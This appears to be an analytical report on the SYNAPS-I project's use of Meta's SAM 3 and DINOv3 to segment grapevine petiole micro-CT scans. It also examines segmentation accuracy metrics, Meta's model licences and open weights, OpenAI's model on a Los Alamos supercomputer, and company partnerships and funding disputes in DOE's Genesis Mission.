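Fine-tuning can also damage what a model has already learned. Tabassum and Ziabari trained SAM on simulated CT scans of 3D-printed metal parts. On real scans that resembled the training data, it outlined metal and pores better than a U-Net that took five neighbouring slices as input. It failed on a much noisier scan. Further training on nine real images from that scan raised its IoU there to almost 0.85 for metal, but only to 0.14 for pores. On the other test scans, its IoU for pores fell by more than 0.15 on average. If SYNAPS-I adapts its vine models to another material, it should therefore keep the originals and test the new versions on petioles again.

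### Which results apply to vines

The poor results without fine-tuning clearly apply here, since Chong and colleagues also saw SAM 3 fail on petioles. SAM 3's trouble with medical words matters less, because fine-tuning can train it to recognize vessels whatever the prompt is.

The medical scores can't be applied to petiole scans, because hospital scanners are much coarser than a synchrotron and a tumour can look very different from one patient to the next. Petioles of one species, scanned at one beamline with the same settings, vary far less. The vine models may therefore score well above 0.8 on new petioles and still do badly on a different plant.

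Any accuracy figure for vines should separate air-filled from water-filled vessels, because air-filled vessels are fairly easy to find without AI. *Shade‐induced reduction of stem nonstructural carbohydrates increases xylem vulnerability to embolism* describes poplar scans from a synchrotron in Trieste. The researchers set a grey-value threshold and used ordinary image software to measure the air-filled vessels. A high average score could come mostly from air-filled vessels and hide poor results on water-filled ones.

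Specialised networks are also a realistic alternative for plants. *MBMSA-UNet* describes a U-Net built to separate individual bamboo cells in micro-CT images. For vines, the obvious comparison is the deep-learning method in *A workflow for segmenting soil and plant X-ray computed tomography images* (Rippner, Raja and colleagues, 2022), which runs in Google's online programming service. Its co-authors include Andrew McElrone, who provided the SYNAPS-I plants, and Dula Parkinson of the Advanced Light Source. Training the workflow's network and Meta's models on the same labelled petioles, then testing both on petioles left out of the training, would show how much accuracy Meta's models add.

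### How a high score can hide a wrong measurement

The accuracy a segmentation needs depends on its use. A rough map, like the "diagnostic-level" results that *From Reconstruction to Interpretation* aims for, is enough to see that an experiment has failed. Estimating how much water a plant can still transport takes more care, and a good overlap score doesn't guarantee a good estimate.

Take a cross-section with ten vessels, each 50 micrometres wide. Two of them contain air, so the petiole has lost 20% of its water transport. These two touch, with a wall between them 3 micrometres thick and 20 micrometres long. Suppose the model outlines everything perfectly, except that it labels this wall as part of the vessels. At one pixel per micrometre, each vessel covers about 1,963 pixels and the wall covers 60. The Dice score for the whole cross-section is:

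Dice = 2 × 19,635 / (19,635 + 19,695) = 0.998

This is almost perfect, but the software now counts nine vessels, one of which is very large. Flow rises with the fourth power of a vessel's width, and so with the square of its area. The merged vessel has 2.03 times the area of a single one, so the software estimates that it used to carry 4.1 times as much water. The real pair carried only twice as much. With the flow through one ordinary vessel as the unit, the estimated loss is:

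Loss = 4.1 / (8 + 4.1) = 34%

An error that lowers the Dice score more can do less harm. If the model instead draws every vessel 2 micrometres too narrow, the estimated flow falls by 15% in full and empty vessels alike, and the share lost doesn't change:

| Error | Dice | Vessels counted | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 10 | 20% |
| Two air-filled vessels merged | 0.998 | 9 | 34% |
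| Every vessel 2 micrometres too narrow | 0.96 | 10 | 20% |

Of the last two models, the one with the higher Dice score is the worse choice for a drought study. Comparing each model's vessel counts and estimated flow with an expert's would be a better test.

Missed vessels can also bias the result, because water-filled ones are harder to see. If the model finds both air-filled vessels but only six of the eight full ones, the estimated loss is 2/8, or 25%, instead of 2/10, or 20%. The bias would shrink as the petiole dries, since vessels become easier to find once they empty. The plant would then seem to lose its capacity to transport water more slowly than it really does.

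The SYNAPS-I team could check for this without any new labels. A petiole doesn't grow or lose vessels in half an hour, so each petiole's total vessel count should stay the same across its scans, six for one and eight for the other. A count that rises as the petiole dries would suggest that the model was missing full vessels at the start.

More samples reduce random errors but not this kind of bias. If the estimate for a single petiole is typically off by 10 percentage points in either direction, the average of two is off by about 7, and the average of 25 by about 2. *Not Quite Anything* (2025) examines the same relationship in medical scans, to find how accurate volume measurements must be to detect a 10% difference between patients and a comparison group. The published SYNAPS-I scans cover only two petioles, which is enough to demonstrate the software but not to draw conclusions about drought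 resistance.

If the labels are right, micro-CT scans give real information about the plant. According to *Non-invasive imaging reveals convergence in root and stem vulnerability to cavitation*, several studies found that drought curves from micro-CT generally agree with direct measurements of water flow. High X-ray doses damage living cells, but grapevines in one experiment still refilled their vessels while researchers scanned them repeatedly over 24 hours.

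The conclusions also depend on which organ is imaged. *The physiology of drought stress in grapevine* explains that petioles and leaves block first in a drought, which cuts them off from the trunk and canes and protects those parts. Even a perfectly labelled petiole would therefore exaggerate the damage if readers took it for a stem, as Meta's description could lead them to do.

### The risk of losing expertise

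Someone has to notice when a segmentation is wrong, and Argyriou, who is also interim leader of the Advanced Light Source's upgrade project, warns that this may become harder. As facilities build decades of knowledge about their instruments into AI pipelines, the people who later have to correct or extend those pipelines may lack it. Scientists who understand the instruments' physics in depth are retiring, and their successors can learn to run the AI without gaining the same experience.

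Argyriou supports the move to AI and proposes setting up training programmes before this generation has gone, to preserve human understanding alongside AI. Argyriou also wants facilities to measure their success by their training of scientists, engineers and AI specialists as well as by their publications. The editorial does not specify what the programmes would teach or who would pay for them.

The warning is plausible for segmentation. It takes experience to tell a phloem fibre from a water-filled vessel, or a real crack from a streak left by the reconstruction. People with that experience labelled the training images for the vine models, and every new kind of sample will need them again to label images and check the results. But tracing vessels for a month probably teaches a student little after the first few days. A training programme could keep the useful part of this work by having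 students label a few slices of each new sample before they see the model's version, which would also give the facility a steady supply of new test data.

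## Licences, secure computers and the case for open weights

SAM 3 fails on petioles until someone fine-tunes it, and the SYNAPS-I team could do that on its own computers only because it had the weights. Meta builds its case for openness on this point. The argument has four steps:

1. National laboratories keep unpublished data and AI models on government computers, not on outside cloud services.
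2. A model that analyses the data therefore has to run on those computers.
3. To run it there, the laboratory needs a copy of the weights.
4. Meta offers its weights for download, so the laboratory can install the models and adapt them.

Meta concludes that its approach "makes this possible". Steps 2 and 3 follow if step 1 is true, but step 1 is hard to check. Meta describes it as the laboratories' practice, while the Advanced Light Source describes it as a requirement, and neither names the rule. Any such rule applies only until the data are published. The vine scans, for instance, are already public, so anyone can send them to any AI service.

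The laboratories also use closed models for some work. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported in January that staff across the national laboratories regularly used OpenAI's models for hundreds of applications, including the design of new materials. OpenAI had not yet installed a model on the Los Alamos supercomputer, so much of this use probably went through an online service. If so, either the rule has exceptions or staff kept sensitive data out of the service.

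### What the weights add

With a typical online service, a user sends an image and gets a result back. The vine pipeline also needs control over training, so that the team can choose its own loss for SAM 3, for example. A company can offer fine-tuning, but it decides which settings customers may change, and the training images still have to leave the laboratory.

The team also attached its own module to DINOv3's internal features, which it could not have done with a service that returned only finished labels. Access to the features also helps researchers find errors. For example, a researcher can measure how similar the features of a patch of phloem fibre are to those of nearby vessels. If they are almost identical, the classifier will probably confuse the two.

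Another advantage is that the laboratory can freeze a version of the model. Suppose a team measures the same variety of vine two years apart, and between the measurements a provider updates its model so that it draws every vessel 5% wider. The estimated flow would rise by 22% under the fourth-power rule, although the plants hadn't changed. A team with its own copy can run the old version on the new scans, or the new version on both sets.

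Having the file also lets a laboratory test the exact model it will use. This matters because Meta's published benchmark scores for its Llama 4 language model came partly from special, unreleased versions, as Kahn (2026) recalls in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. The version everyone could download did not perform as well.

In return, the laboratory has to supply the GPUs, install the software and fix what breaks, all of which a service provider would otherwise do.

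### A closed model on a government supercomputer

Open Source For You went further than Meta and wrongly reported that SAM 3 and DINOv3 were the only foundation models able to run inside DOE's secure computing infrastructure. A closed OpenAI model was already running on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos in New Mexico.

OpenAI announced the agreement on January 30, 2025, in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*. The company would work with Microsoft to install an OpenAI reasoning model on Venado for researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three laboratories responsible for US nuclear weapons. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed in August that OpenAI's o3 was running there on a classified network. Planned uses included research on how plutonium ages and on safeguards against biological threats.

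An OpenAI representative arrived at the laboratory in May 2025 with armed security and the weights in locked metal briefcases, according to a Vox report quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The laboratory then had the weights on site, but OpenAI still treated them as secret.

Vox says Venado was used for general research until it moved to the classified network in August. Los Alamos says the move came before o3 started running on the machine. If Vox has the order right, o3, a closed model, first ran in conditions much closer to those of SYNAPS-I, whose data are unpublished but not classified.

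Few of the terms are public. For work on nuclear security, OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice from its researchers with security clearances. It did not say who carries out the review or who can veto a project. The announcements also leave out the price, whether the laboratories may fine-tune the model, and whether they can keep it when the agreement ends.

The table compares the two arrangements with an ordinary online service:

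| | Online service | o3 on Venado | SAM 3 and DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data go | To the provider's computers | They stay at Los Alamos | They stay at the laboratory |
| What the laboratory needs first | An account or contract | An agreement with OpenAI | Acceptance of Meta's licence |
| Fine-tuning | Only as the provider permits | Not announced | Yes |
| Copies for other laboratories | No | Three laboratories share one machine | Yes, under the same licence |
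| Nuclear weapons research | Depends on the contract | Yes, with a review of uses | Doubtful |

Venado shows that a laboratory can use a closed model without sending data out. Meta's statement still fairly describes SYNAPS-I, since a research team could hardly expect a company to negotiate a special delivery of a segmentation model. With open weights, the team could start without negotiating a contract with Meta, change the models as it liked and copy them to both NERSC and Argonne. FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push* reports that DOE has signed memorandums with 24 companies, including OpenAI. These memorandums may make negotiated access easier.

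The laboratory could also have kept the work in-house without SAM 3 or DINOv3. It could train its own U-Net, which would never have to leave its computers. The first version of SAM was also available, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence according to the software company Roboflow, and Berkeley Lab had already built its Zenesis program on it. The advantage of SAM 3 and DINOv3 was probably a more accurate starting point, but the published results on vines don't yet settle this.

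### What Meta's licences allow

Meta wrote its own licences for the two models, the *SAM License* (2025) and the *DINOv3 License* (2025), which are nearly identical. Both let anyone who accepts them use, copy, modify and distribute the models worldwide without paying royalties. Neither bans commercial use, so a company that brings samples to a beamline can also benefit from the models.

A laboratory owns the changes it makes to Meta's models. Berkeley's vine models therefore belong to Berkeley as far as Meta is concerned, although Meta still owns the original models inside them. The licences do not require the laboratory to send its improvements or data back to Meta.

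Anyone who shares a Meta model, or a modified version of it, must do so under Meta's licence and include a copy of that licence. For DINOv3, they must also display the words "Built with DINOv3" on a website, in the documentation or somewhere similar. Different contractors run most of the national laboratories for DOE, so a transfer from Berkeley to Argonne probably counts as distribution to a third party. The shared model store planned for DOE's science cloud would have to track these conditions for every model derived from Meta's.

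Researchers must acknowledge the models in publications. Meta provides no support or warranty, and researchers must indemnify it against claims by others arising from their use of the models. Meta would not be liable if a faulty outline led to a wrong result.

Users must share contact details before downloading SAM 3 or SAM 3.1, which is a small hurdle for a national laboratory. Once the laboratory has the files, it needs no further contact with Meta.

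### Military and nuclear uses

The restrictions could matter more to DOE than to most users, because the department is responsible for nuclear weapons as well as basic science. Both licences forbid two groups of uses:

- any activity subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules on exporting weapons and related technical information
- end uses that trade controls prohibit, "including those related to military or warfare purposes, nuclear industries or applications"

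The ban on ITAR activities is clear and broad. If a manufacturer brought an ITAR-controlled missile part to a beamline, the team could not use SAM 3 to look for cracks in it, even if the part and images never left the United States.

The clause on nuclear uses is harder to interpret. On a narrow reading, "those" refers to end uses that trade controls already prohibit, such as helping a sanctioned country's weapons programme. Ordinary research on American reactors would then be allowed. On a broad reading, Meta considers all nuclear applications prohibited, and a scan of reactor steel would break the licence.

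The narrow reading fits the grammar better. Meta's earlier *LLaMA License Agreement*, for an early language model, also bans use for "military purposes or in the service of nuclear technology" without any reference to trade controls, and Meta could have reused that wording if it had wanted the same ban for SAM 3. But a cautious laboratory lawyer might still prefer not to rely on the narrow reading, since the SAM 3 clause explicitly names nuclear industries.

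The vine work is permitted under either reading of the licence. The uncertainty affects other parts of the Genesis Mission, such as Prometheus, which applies AI to nuclear power, and HERALD, which will scan documents for sensitive nuclear information. It could also affect SYNAPS-I if a visiting team brought reactor materials. The licence may therefore rule out using the open model for work that OpenAI's closed model already does on Venado under a negotiated agreement.

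DOE could ask Meta for an exception to remove the doubt, since the licences allow changes that both sides sign. This would be much simpler than the Venado agreement, but the laboratory would again need a company's consent for a particular use.

### Termination and changes to the terms

Neither licence has an end date, but Meta can terminate either one if the user breaks any of its terms. The user must then delete the model and stop using it. Either licence also ends automatically if the user sues anyone, claiming that the model or its output infringes the user's intellectual property.

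Losing the licence would be serious for a project that relied on the models, and owning its modifications would be little help because the fine-tuned versions contain Meta's weights. But Meta has no obvious reason to act against a use that it advertises, and a laboratory that follows the terms cannot lose the licence just because Meta changes its mind about openness.

Meta can change the terms, however. New terms must be "similar in spirit" to the old ones, but they take effect immediately, and anyone who keeps using the model accepts them. The conditions on a laboratory's copy of SAM 3 can therefore change even if the copy itself does not. A clearer ban on nuclear research might well count as similar in spirit, but a demand for payment probably would not, since free use is central to the present licence.

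The drafting is careless in places. The DINOv3 licence has eight sections, but its list of sections that remain in force after termination includes a ninth. Meta corrected the list in the SAM licence three months later. The mistake is unlikely to affect work at a beamline, but it suggests that Meta adapted the text from another agreement, which may also explain the awkward clause on nuclear uses.

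Another clause forbids users to "reverse engineer, decompile or discover the underlying components" of the models. This is odd for a release that includes the code and weights. Read literally, it might cover research into how the models work. Meta surely doesn't object to ordinary inspection of features, which its researchers describe as a main use of DINOv3, but the licence doesn't specify which kinds of inspection are allowed.

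### Why "open weights" is the better term

Meta calls both models "open source". The best-known standard for that term is the Open Source Definition, maintained by the nonprofit Open Source Initiative. It requires a licence to let people use, modify and share the software for any purpose, including ones that many people find objectionable, such as weapons research.

Meta's licences don't meet this definition because the ban on ITAR activities excludes a whole field, however one reads the nuclear clause. The first SAM was released under Apache 2.0, which has no such restriction and meets the definition. SAM's licensing has therefore become less open since 2023, although the models have improved.

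The Open Source Initiative published a separate definition for AI systems in 2024. It adds that developers should describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The DINOv3 paper explains how Meta selected the training images, but an outsider could not easily assemble a similar collection.

Whether the models are called "open source" makes little practical difference for SYNAPS-I. Meta's argument depends on users being able to download, modify and run the models, and the licences allow all of that. The label matters when a laboratory assumes it can use an "open source" model for anything, as it could with software under Apache 2.0.

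### Meta's changing release policy

The laboratories can rely on the models they already have, but they can be less certain that Meta will release better ones on similar terms, because its policy changed more than once in 2026.

On March 27, Meta released the weights of SAM 3.1. Less than two weeks later, it launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, but did not release its weights. Muse Spark handles text and images. Kahn reported that outsiders could use it only through Meta's own products, except for selected partners, who had access to a private preview. That made it more closed than rivals' paid models. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

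Meta's post on SYNAPS-I, which includes a section on why open source matters, followed in July. That month, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for American open models in the Wall Street Journal. Nolan (2026) reports in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* that Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of open-weight models small enough for a laptop, on August 10, together with a 6,500-word essay by Zuckerberg. Nolan describes a coordinated media campaign and suggests that openness gives Meta a political argument for government support.

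The SYNAPS-I post fits that campaign because it shows a government programme benefiting from Meta's policy. This helps to explain why the post gives much more space to downloads than to accuracy. Its usefulness to the campaign doesn't weaken the argument, since the team does need the weights.

In August, Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. It did so on October 15, under the name Muse Spark Open, as PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms. By then Meta had launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it intends to keep proprietary, as Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Meta now seems to release the weights of strong language models but keep its best ones proprietary.

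At a beamline, Muse Spark Open could turn complicated requests into prompts for SAM 3 without sending anything to an outside service. However, it has 816 billion parameters, almost 1,000 times as many as SAM 3. Meta runs it on two high-end desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them, according to its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

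It also comes with another new licence, the Muse Model License, which has "limited commercial terms" and makes the model free for many developers but not all. A laboratory therefore has to read the terms of each release, because it can't assume that a future SAM 4 would have the same licence as SAM 3, or that Meta would release its weights at all. Meta has so far been more open with its vision models than with its language models, perhaps because it has less to lose by giving them away. That could change if Meta moved its best image analysis into the Muse models.

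### What a laboratory would keep

The vine pipeline would still work if Meta stopped releasing weights, because the laboratories would keep their copies of SAM 3 and DINOv3, their fine-tuned versions, and the right to keep modifying and sharing them. Storage is not an obstacle, since SAM 3 takes up about 1.7 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, less than a fifth of the size of the raw data from petiole 22.

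The laboratories would lose improvements like the faster tracking in SAM 3.1. They would also have to update the software themselves for new chips and operating systems. Meta never promised these updates, but active projects usually get them, and abandoned ones gradually become harder to run.

Over several years, falling behind would be the larger loss. Other developers might offer better open models, or DOE could train its own. DINOv3 would be easier to replace than SAM 3, because DINOv3's training needs no labels and Meta has published the method. Replacing SAM 3 would require a large labelling effort as well as computing time.

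SYNAPS-I's plan to train its own model would reduce this dependence, whether or not that is the plan's purpose. In the meantime, the team could protect itself with little effort by archiving the weights, code, licence texts and labelled petioles together. It could then fine-tune any new model on the same slices and compare it with the old one before switching.

Users of a closed model have fewer options if they lose access to it. According to the Vox report that van der Weij quotes, demand for o3 at Los Alamos was overwhelming from the start, and Grider, who works there, was surprised at how quickly people became dependent on it. The laboratory has since reported that use of the models on Venado increased during the partnership's first year. If OpenAI ended the agreement, those researchers' continued access to the model would depend on a contract that the public can't read.

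## How companies take part in the Genesis Mission, and where Meta fits

OpenAI's agreement for the Venado supercomputer involves unusually close cooperation. More often, a company signs a general memorandum with DOE, joins the Genesis Mission Consortium, joins a funded team or pledges computing time. IBM has done all four. Meta is not on DOE's published partner lists, but SYNAPS-I could obtain Meta's models without any of these arrangements because anyone who accepts the licences can download them.

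### Memorandums with 24 organisations

DOE announced the memorandums on December 18, 2025, less than a month after the executive order. A memorandum of understanding records that two sides intend to work together, and it usually doesn't oblige either to pay or deliver anything. According to DOE's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), the signatories had either responded to a public request for information or already had Genesis-related projects with DOE or its laboratories. The announcement doesn't include any amounts of money.

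The signatories include AI developers such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, chip makers such as AMD, Intel and Nvidia, and cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services. A few are other kinds of organizations, such as XPRIZE, which runs prize competitions. The signatory Project Prometheus is a company, not the nuclear-power project Prometheus that holds the largest Genesis award.

A signatory becomes publicly associated with the programme and gets a contact at DOE, which may help it win contracts later. The only condition in the announcement is that products made for Genesis must be "architecture-agnostic", meaning they should not tie DOE to one supplier's hardware or systems. For example, the vine pipeline ran on Nvidia chips at NERSC, but a laboratory with AMD chips should be able to use it too. Open weights make that easier because the laboratory can adapt the software to its own machines.

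### The Consortium

DOE launched the Consortium on February 9, 2026, as a single point of contact for companies, laboratories and universities. The nonprofit research institute RTI International administers it through TechWerx, an intermediary between DOE and outside partners. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists four areas for working groups:

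- developing and validating AI models
- data integration and standards
- supercomputing and cloud infrastructure
- robotics and automation

Members also get help finding partners for funding applications and can attend workshops and technology showcases. Joining does not by itself start a research project. RTI expects members to work together under later project agreements, which would presumably settle who does what and who owns the results.

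In July 2026 the Consortium had 41 outside member organisations, plus DOE's 17 national laboratories and five nuclear security sites. Genesis director Darío Gil told Wilkinson in November that membership had grown to around 70. Wilkinson compares this with about 40 in July, so the figure of 70 probably leaves out the laboratories and nuclear sites. Some of the new members may be universities, which DOE was preparing to bring in that summer.

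### Places on funded teams

A funding agreement commits a company to much more than a memorandum does, because it comes with a budget and a defined piece of work. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reports that DOE required large teams in the competition it opened in March to include a private partner, and encouraged small teams to find one. Companies made up 157 of the 342 institutions in the July awards, but the requirement probably explains little of this, since nearly all of those awards seem to have gone to small teams. Companies must have had their own reasons to join, such as working with the laboratories' scientists and getting early access to results.

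IBM leads one of the projects, according to GovConWire. Nvidia takes part in several of the larger awards DOE announced in October, which cover quantum computing, fusion, accelerator design and microelectronics.

Companies may also contribute their own resources to a project, which DOE calls cost share. One funded team raised more than $200 million from industry this way, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). That is over three times the programme's largest federal award, the $60 million for Prometheus. A company withdrawing could harm a team like that more than a cut by DOE would.

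A company's place on a team is final only once DOE and the team's lead organisation sign a funding agreement. For this reason, Berkeley Lab listed its part in 39 projects led by others as pending.

### What the pledges are worth

On July 22, the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments from Consortium members. They include computing time, access to AI models, cloud services, expertise, research partnerships and some direct funding, but DOE does not give the share of each. On October 8, the White House announced $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits from 11 partners:

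| Partner | Pledge |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1 billion |
| AMD | $500 million |
| OpenAI | $200 million |
| Anthropic | $150 million |
| Google | $150 million |
| Six others, together | About $400 million |

The July and October sums add up to $3.2 billion, but Wilkinson put the combined industry total at $2.5 billion in November. The October figure therefore probably includes most of the July commitments.

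The pledges also cover several years. Nvidia will provide its $1 billion over five years (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years*). That averages $200 million a year, and much of it may never reach a DOE laboratory. Nvidia plans to support university research, American quantum technology and cloud providers that serve government missions, according to the Chinese financial news agency 财联社 (2026, *英伟达承诺5年投入10亿美元助力美国“超级智能”，深度参与“创世纪计划”*). IBM's pledge of up to $50 million in access to quantum computers also runs for five years.

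Computing credits, which are allowances to use a provider's machines, are harder to value than cash because their stated value depends on the price the provider sets. Suppose a company pledges $10 million in credits at $4 per GPU-hour, which buys 2.5 million GPU-hours. If the laboratory could have bought the same time elsewhere for $2 an hour, the credits save it only $5 million. If supplying an hour costs the company $1, the pledge costs it $2.5 million, or less if some credits expire unused. The company can announce the pledge as $10 million in either case.

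Credits are also of limited use if the machines are busy. Large cloud providers already lack the capacity to meet demand, and it is unclear how they will set aside the promised computing for scientists, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达、AMD、OpenAI等巨头承诺24亿美元，特朗普政府借AI推动联邦科研* (2026), a Chinese report on the October pledges. Waiting for a machine may not matter for a simulation that can run overnight, but it would at a beamline, where users need results during the experiment.

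According to Meta, SYNAPS-I's unpublished scans stay on government computers, so the project might get little from cloud credits. Credits also can't pay an expert to label slices of each new kind of sample, but direct funding could. The missing breakdown of the pledges into credits and direct funding therefore matters more than their total.

### Meta's formal status

Meta does not appear on the lists that name their members in full, and its status in the other two groups is unclear:

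| Group | Organisations | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandums, December 2025 | 24 | Not listed |
| DOE partner list, June 2026 | 66 | Not listed |
| Collaborators on the Genesis home page, June 2026 | 8 | Not listed |
| October 2026 pledges | 11, five named in press reports | Unclear |
| Consortium, November 2026 | About 70 | Unclear |

Meta's absence from the Department of Energy's partner list is weak evidence about its involvement, because Anthropic is missing too. Anthropic had signed a memorandum six months before the list and made one of the largest pledges four months after it. The list does include two organizations that help scientists use Meta's SAM 3 model. Hugging Face offers it for download, and Kitware's Tomviz software gives users at Brookhaven access to it.

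The eight logos on the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* home page are even less informative, since they are only a selection. Meta could be one of the six October partners missing from the press reports. If so, its pledge is part of the roughly $400 million those six promised together. It could also have joined the Consortium, since neither DOE's July announcement nor Wilkinson's November article lists all the members.

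Meta could also have a research agreement with Berkeley Lab. In its post on SYNAPS-I, Meta does not mention such an agreement, any payment to the laboratory, or membership of the Consortium. It could still be one of the project's unnamed company partners.

Meta tends to mention its funding when it provides any. In a November 2026 press release on medicine, Meta credits both its research funding and its open-weight models, and describes academic partnerships that provide both. The SYNAPS-I post credits only the models. That omission makes a payment to the project less likely, though it doesn't rule out an unpaid agreement or informal help from Meta's engineers.

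Meta and the SYNAPS-I team were probably in contact by July, since Meta's post gives the number of GPUs and includes a picture of a labelled vine stem. They may have made contact only after the work was done. The team could download and fine-tune both models without a listed partnership and without telling Meta.

### What the laboratories and Meta gain

The laboratories get two trained models for free and control their data, any changes they make to the models, and which version they run. DINOv3 took roughly 9 million chip-hours to develop, which would cost $18 million at an assumed $2 an hour. That figure excludes staff and the labels for SAM 3. DOE could not reasonably add this sum to the industry pledges, because Meta had already spent the money for its own purposes and offers everyone the same models. The pledge totals are therefore a poor guide to how useful each company is to scientists.

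In return, Meta gets an example of its models working on unfamiliar images, and publicity for its open-weights campaign. A national laboratory is especially useful for publicity because it has stricter needs than most users and no obvious interest in promoting Meta. Each additional laboratory costs Meta almost nothing, so even a modest gain in reputation makes the arrangement worthwhile.

Other companies can get more from Genesis than Meta does from SYNAPS-I. *White House Orders AI for Science*, an article published soon after the programme began, describes a plan to share federal data and resources with leading AI companies. The data could help them build better scientific models. Meta's licences give it no such data from SYNAPS-I, though a separate agreement could.

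Some partners also sell to DOE. At Argonne, Nvidia and Oracle are building the department's largest supercomputer for science, and Nvidia would benefit if more researchers came to rely on AI that runs on its chips. It can also benefit from SYNAPS-I, where Meta's models run on Nvidia A100s. Free credits could similarly benefit a provider by encouraging scientists to build their software around its service. When the credits run out, the scientists must pay the provider or rewrite the software. A team with open weights can move to another machine more easily.

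Relying on a downloaded model also has drawbacks for the laboratories. Unlike a company on a funded team, which has agreed to do certain work, Meta has no obligation to support them. DOE also has no control over how Meta describes the results. A research agreement could have required both sides to publish accuracy figures along with the speed, which would have made the vine demonstration more useful to other facilities.

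Meta's models may also suit a smaller share of Genesis as the programme grows. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that federal agencies promised the programme more than $5 billion in July. The Defense Department alone plans to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion the year after. One of the programme's new challenges is to use AI agents to speed up the design of weapons components. Meta's licences forbid activities subject to the US arms export rules, so teams on much of this work would need Meta's permission or a different model.

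### Whether Genesis takes money from other research

Critics object most to where DOE gets the money for Genesis. At a congressional hearing, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, called the programme a "Genesis tax" on the rest of DOE's research, according to the American Institute of Physics. Energy Secretary Chris Wright replied that Genesis doesn't take money away from the Office of Science, which funds most of DOE's basic research, because AI tools are useful in every field.

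Wright's answer doesn't settle the matter, because a physicist who loses a grant may well find SAM 3 useful but still needs money to pay students. Wright would have a stronger case if DOE showed that spending on each field, excluding Genesis, had stayed the same.

How much each programme loses depends on how DOE spreads the cuts. Around the time of the executive order, the journalist Adrian Cho put the Office of Science's annual budget at $8.2 billion. If the first $320 million for Genesis came entirely from that budget, it would take 3.9% of it. Most programmes could manage an even cut of that size, though it would be unpleasant. A few could lose far more if DOE concentrated the cuts on them.

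Almeida (2026) reports that nuclear physics researchers learned in March that their programme budgets would fall by about a third in fiscal 2026, although Congress had kept the Office of Science's funding fairly steady. Almeida attributes the cut to an internal transfer to Genesis. The article appeared on a commercial blog about grants, so it needs confirmation from budget documents or a stronger source.

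In a November interview with Zhang, Gil denied reports of such diversions. He may be right in that DOE spent each sum as Congress allowed, but Foster's complaint could still be valid if programme managers had to favour AI projects within a fixed budget.

SYNAPS-I has a stake in both sides of this dispute. Its funding comes from the first $320 million. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that $30 million of that went to Argonne for the ModCon consortium. But the project also depends on X-ray sources that the Office of Science pays to run. If that office had to shorten their operating hours, the models would have fewer scans to label.

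### Cuts to science across the government

The same complaint applies beyond DOE. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told a House committee in July that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). He also said that the $5 billion for AI in science would come from agencies such as NASA and the National Science Foundation (NSF). At least part of the $5 billion is therefore likely to be redirected research money, and scientists outside the favoured fields could get less support despite the pledge.

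Lawmakers also asked about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the government had held up. Kratsios was not aware of the details but argued that NSF should be more deliberate about what it funds. Representative Zoe Lofgren accused the White House of interfering directly in NSF's work, according to FedScoop. Another dispute concerned a proposed rule that would let political appointees, rather than expert reviewers, choose which research to fund. Kratsios said NSF would continue to award grants on merit.

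Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, warned in April that budget cuts at the agencies leading Genesis could undermine the mission's own goals. AI for science needs people to run experiments, collect data and check the results, and their salaries often come from ordinary research budgets.

Asked how DOE would measure the goal of doubling scientific productivity, Secretary Wright mentioned getting the equivalent of $2 trillion of research for $1 trillion. This measure divides output by cost, so a budget cut doesn't count against the programme, but the country could still end up with less research. For example, if funding fell by 20% and productivity rose by 10%, total output would fall by 12% (0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88).

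Congress has not approved all the money sought for Genesis either. Both chambers rejected the White House's request for a $1.2 billion budget for DOE's AI and quantum office. In November, Senate appropriators recommended up to about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three DOE offices. Congress had not passed a final budget by late November, and DOE's temporary funding ran only until December 11.

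Gil told Wilkinson that partnerships matter partly because funding limits the programme. Companies have pledged $2.5 billion over several years, more than five times what the Senate proposed for one year. A programme that relies on pledges has to shape its work around what companies offer. That suits projects that need GPUs or language models, but it would do little for a facility that needs another beamline scientist.

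### Company influence

Companies were involved in Genesis from early on. Representatives of 24 technology companies met Wright, Kratsios and Gil at the White House on the day DOE announced the memorandums. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives* (Long, 2025) describes this as the first official meeting on the executive order. The companies therefore had a chance to make their case before DOE set its list of national challenges in February and invited applications in March. This doesn't prove that they changed the list or the invitation, and the government could hardly plan to use their computers and models without talking to them.

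Companies have more lasting influence through the Consortium's working groups, which members lead. One group deals with how to develop and validate AI models. Companies know a great deal about testing their models, but they also benefit from tests that those models pass easily. For example, a model can get a high Dice score on vine images and still produce the wrong vessel count. DOE could limit this problem by having scientists who use the results choose the tests, and by publishing failures as well as successes.

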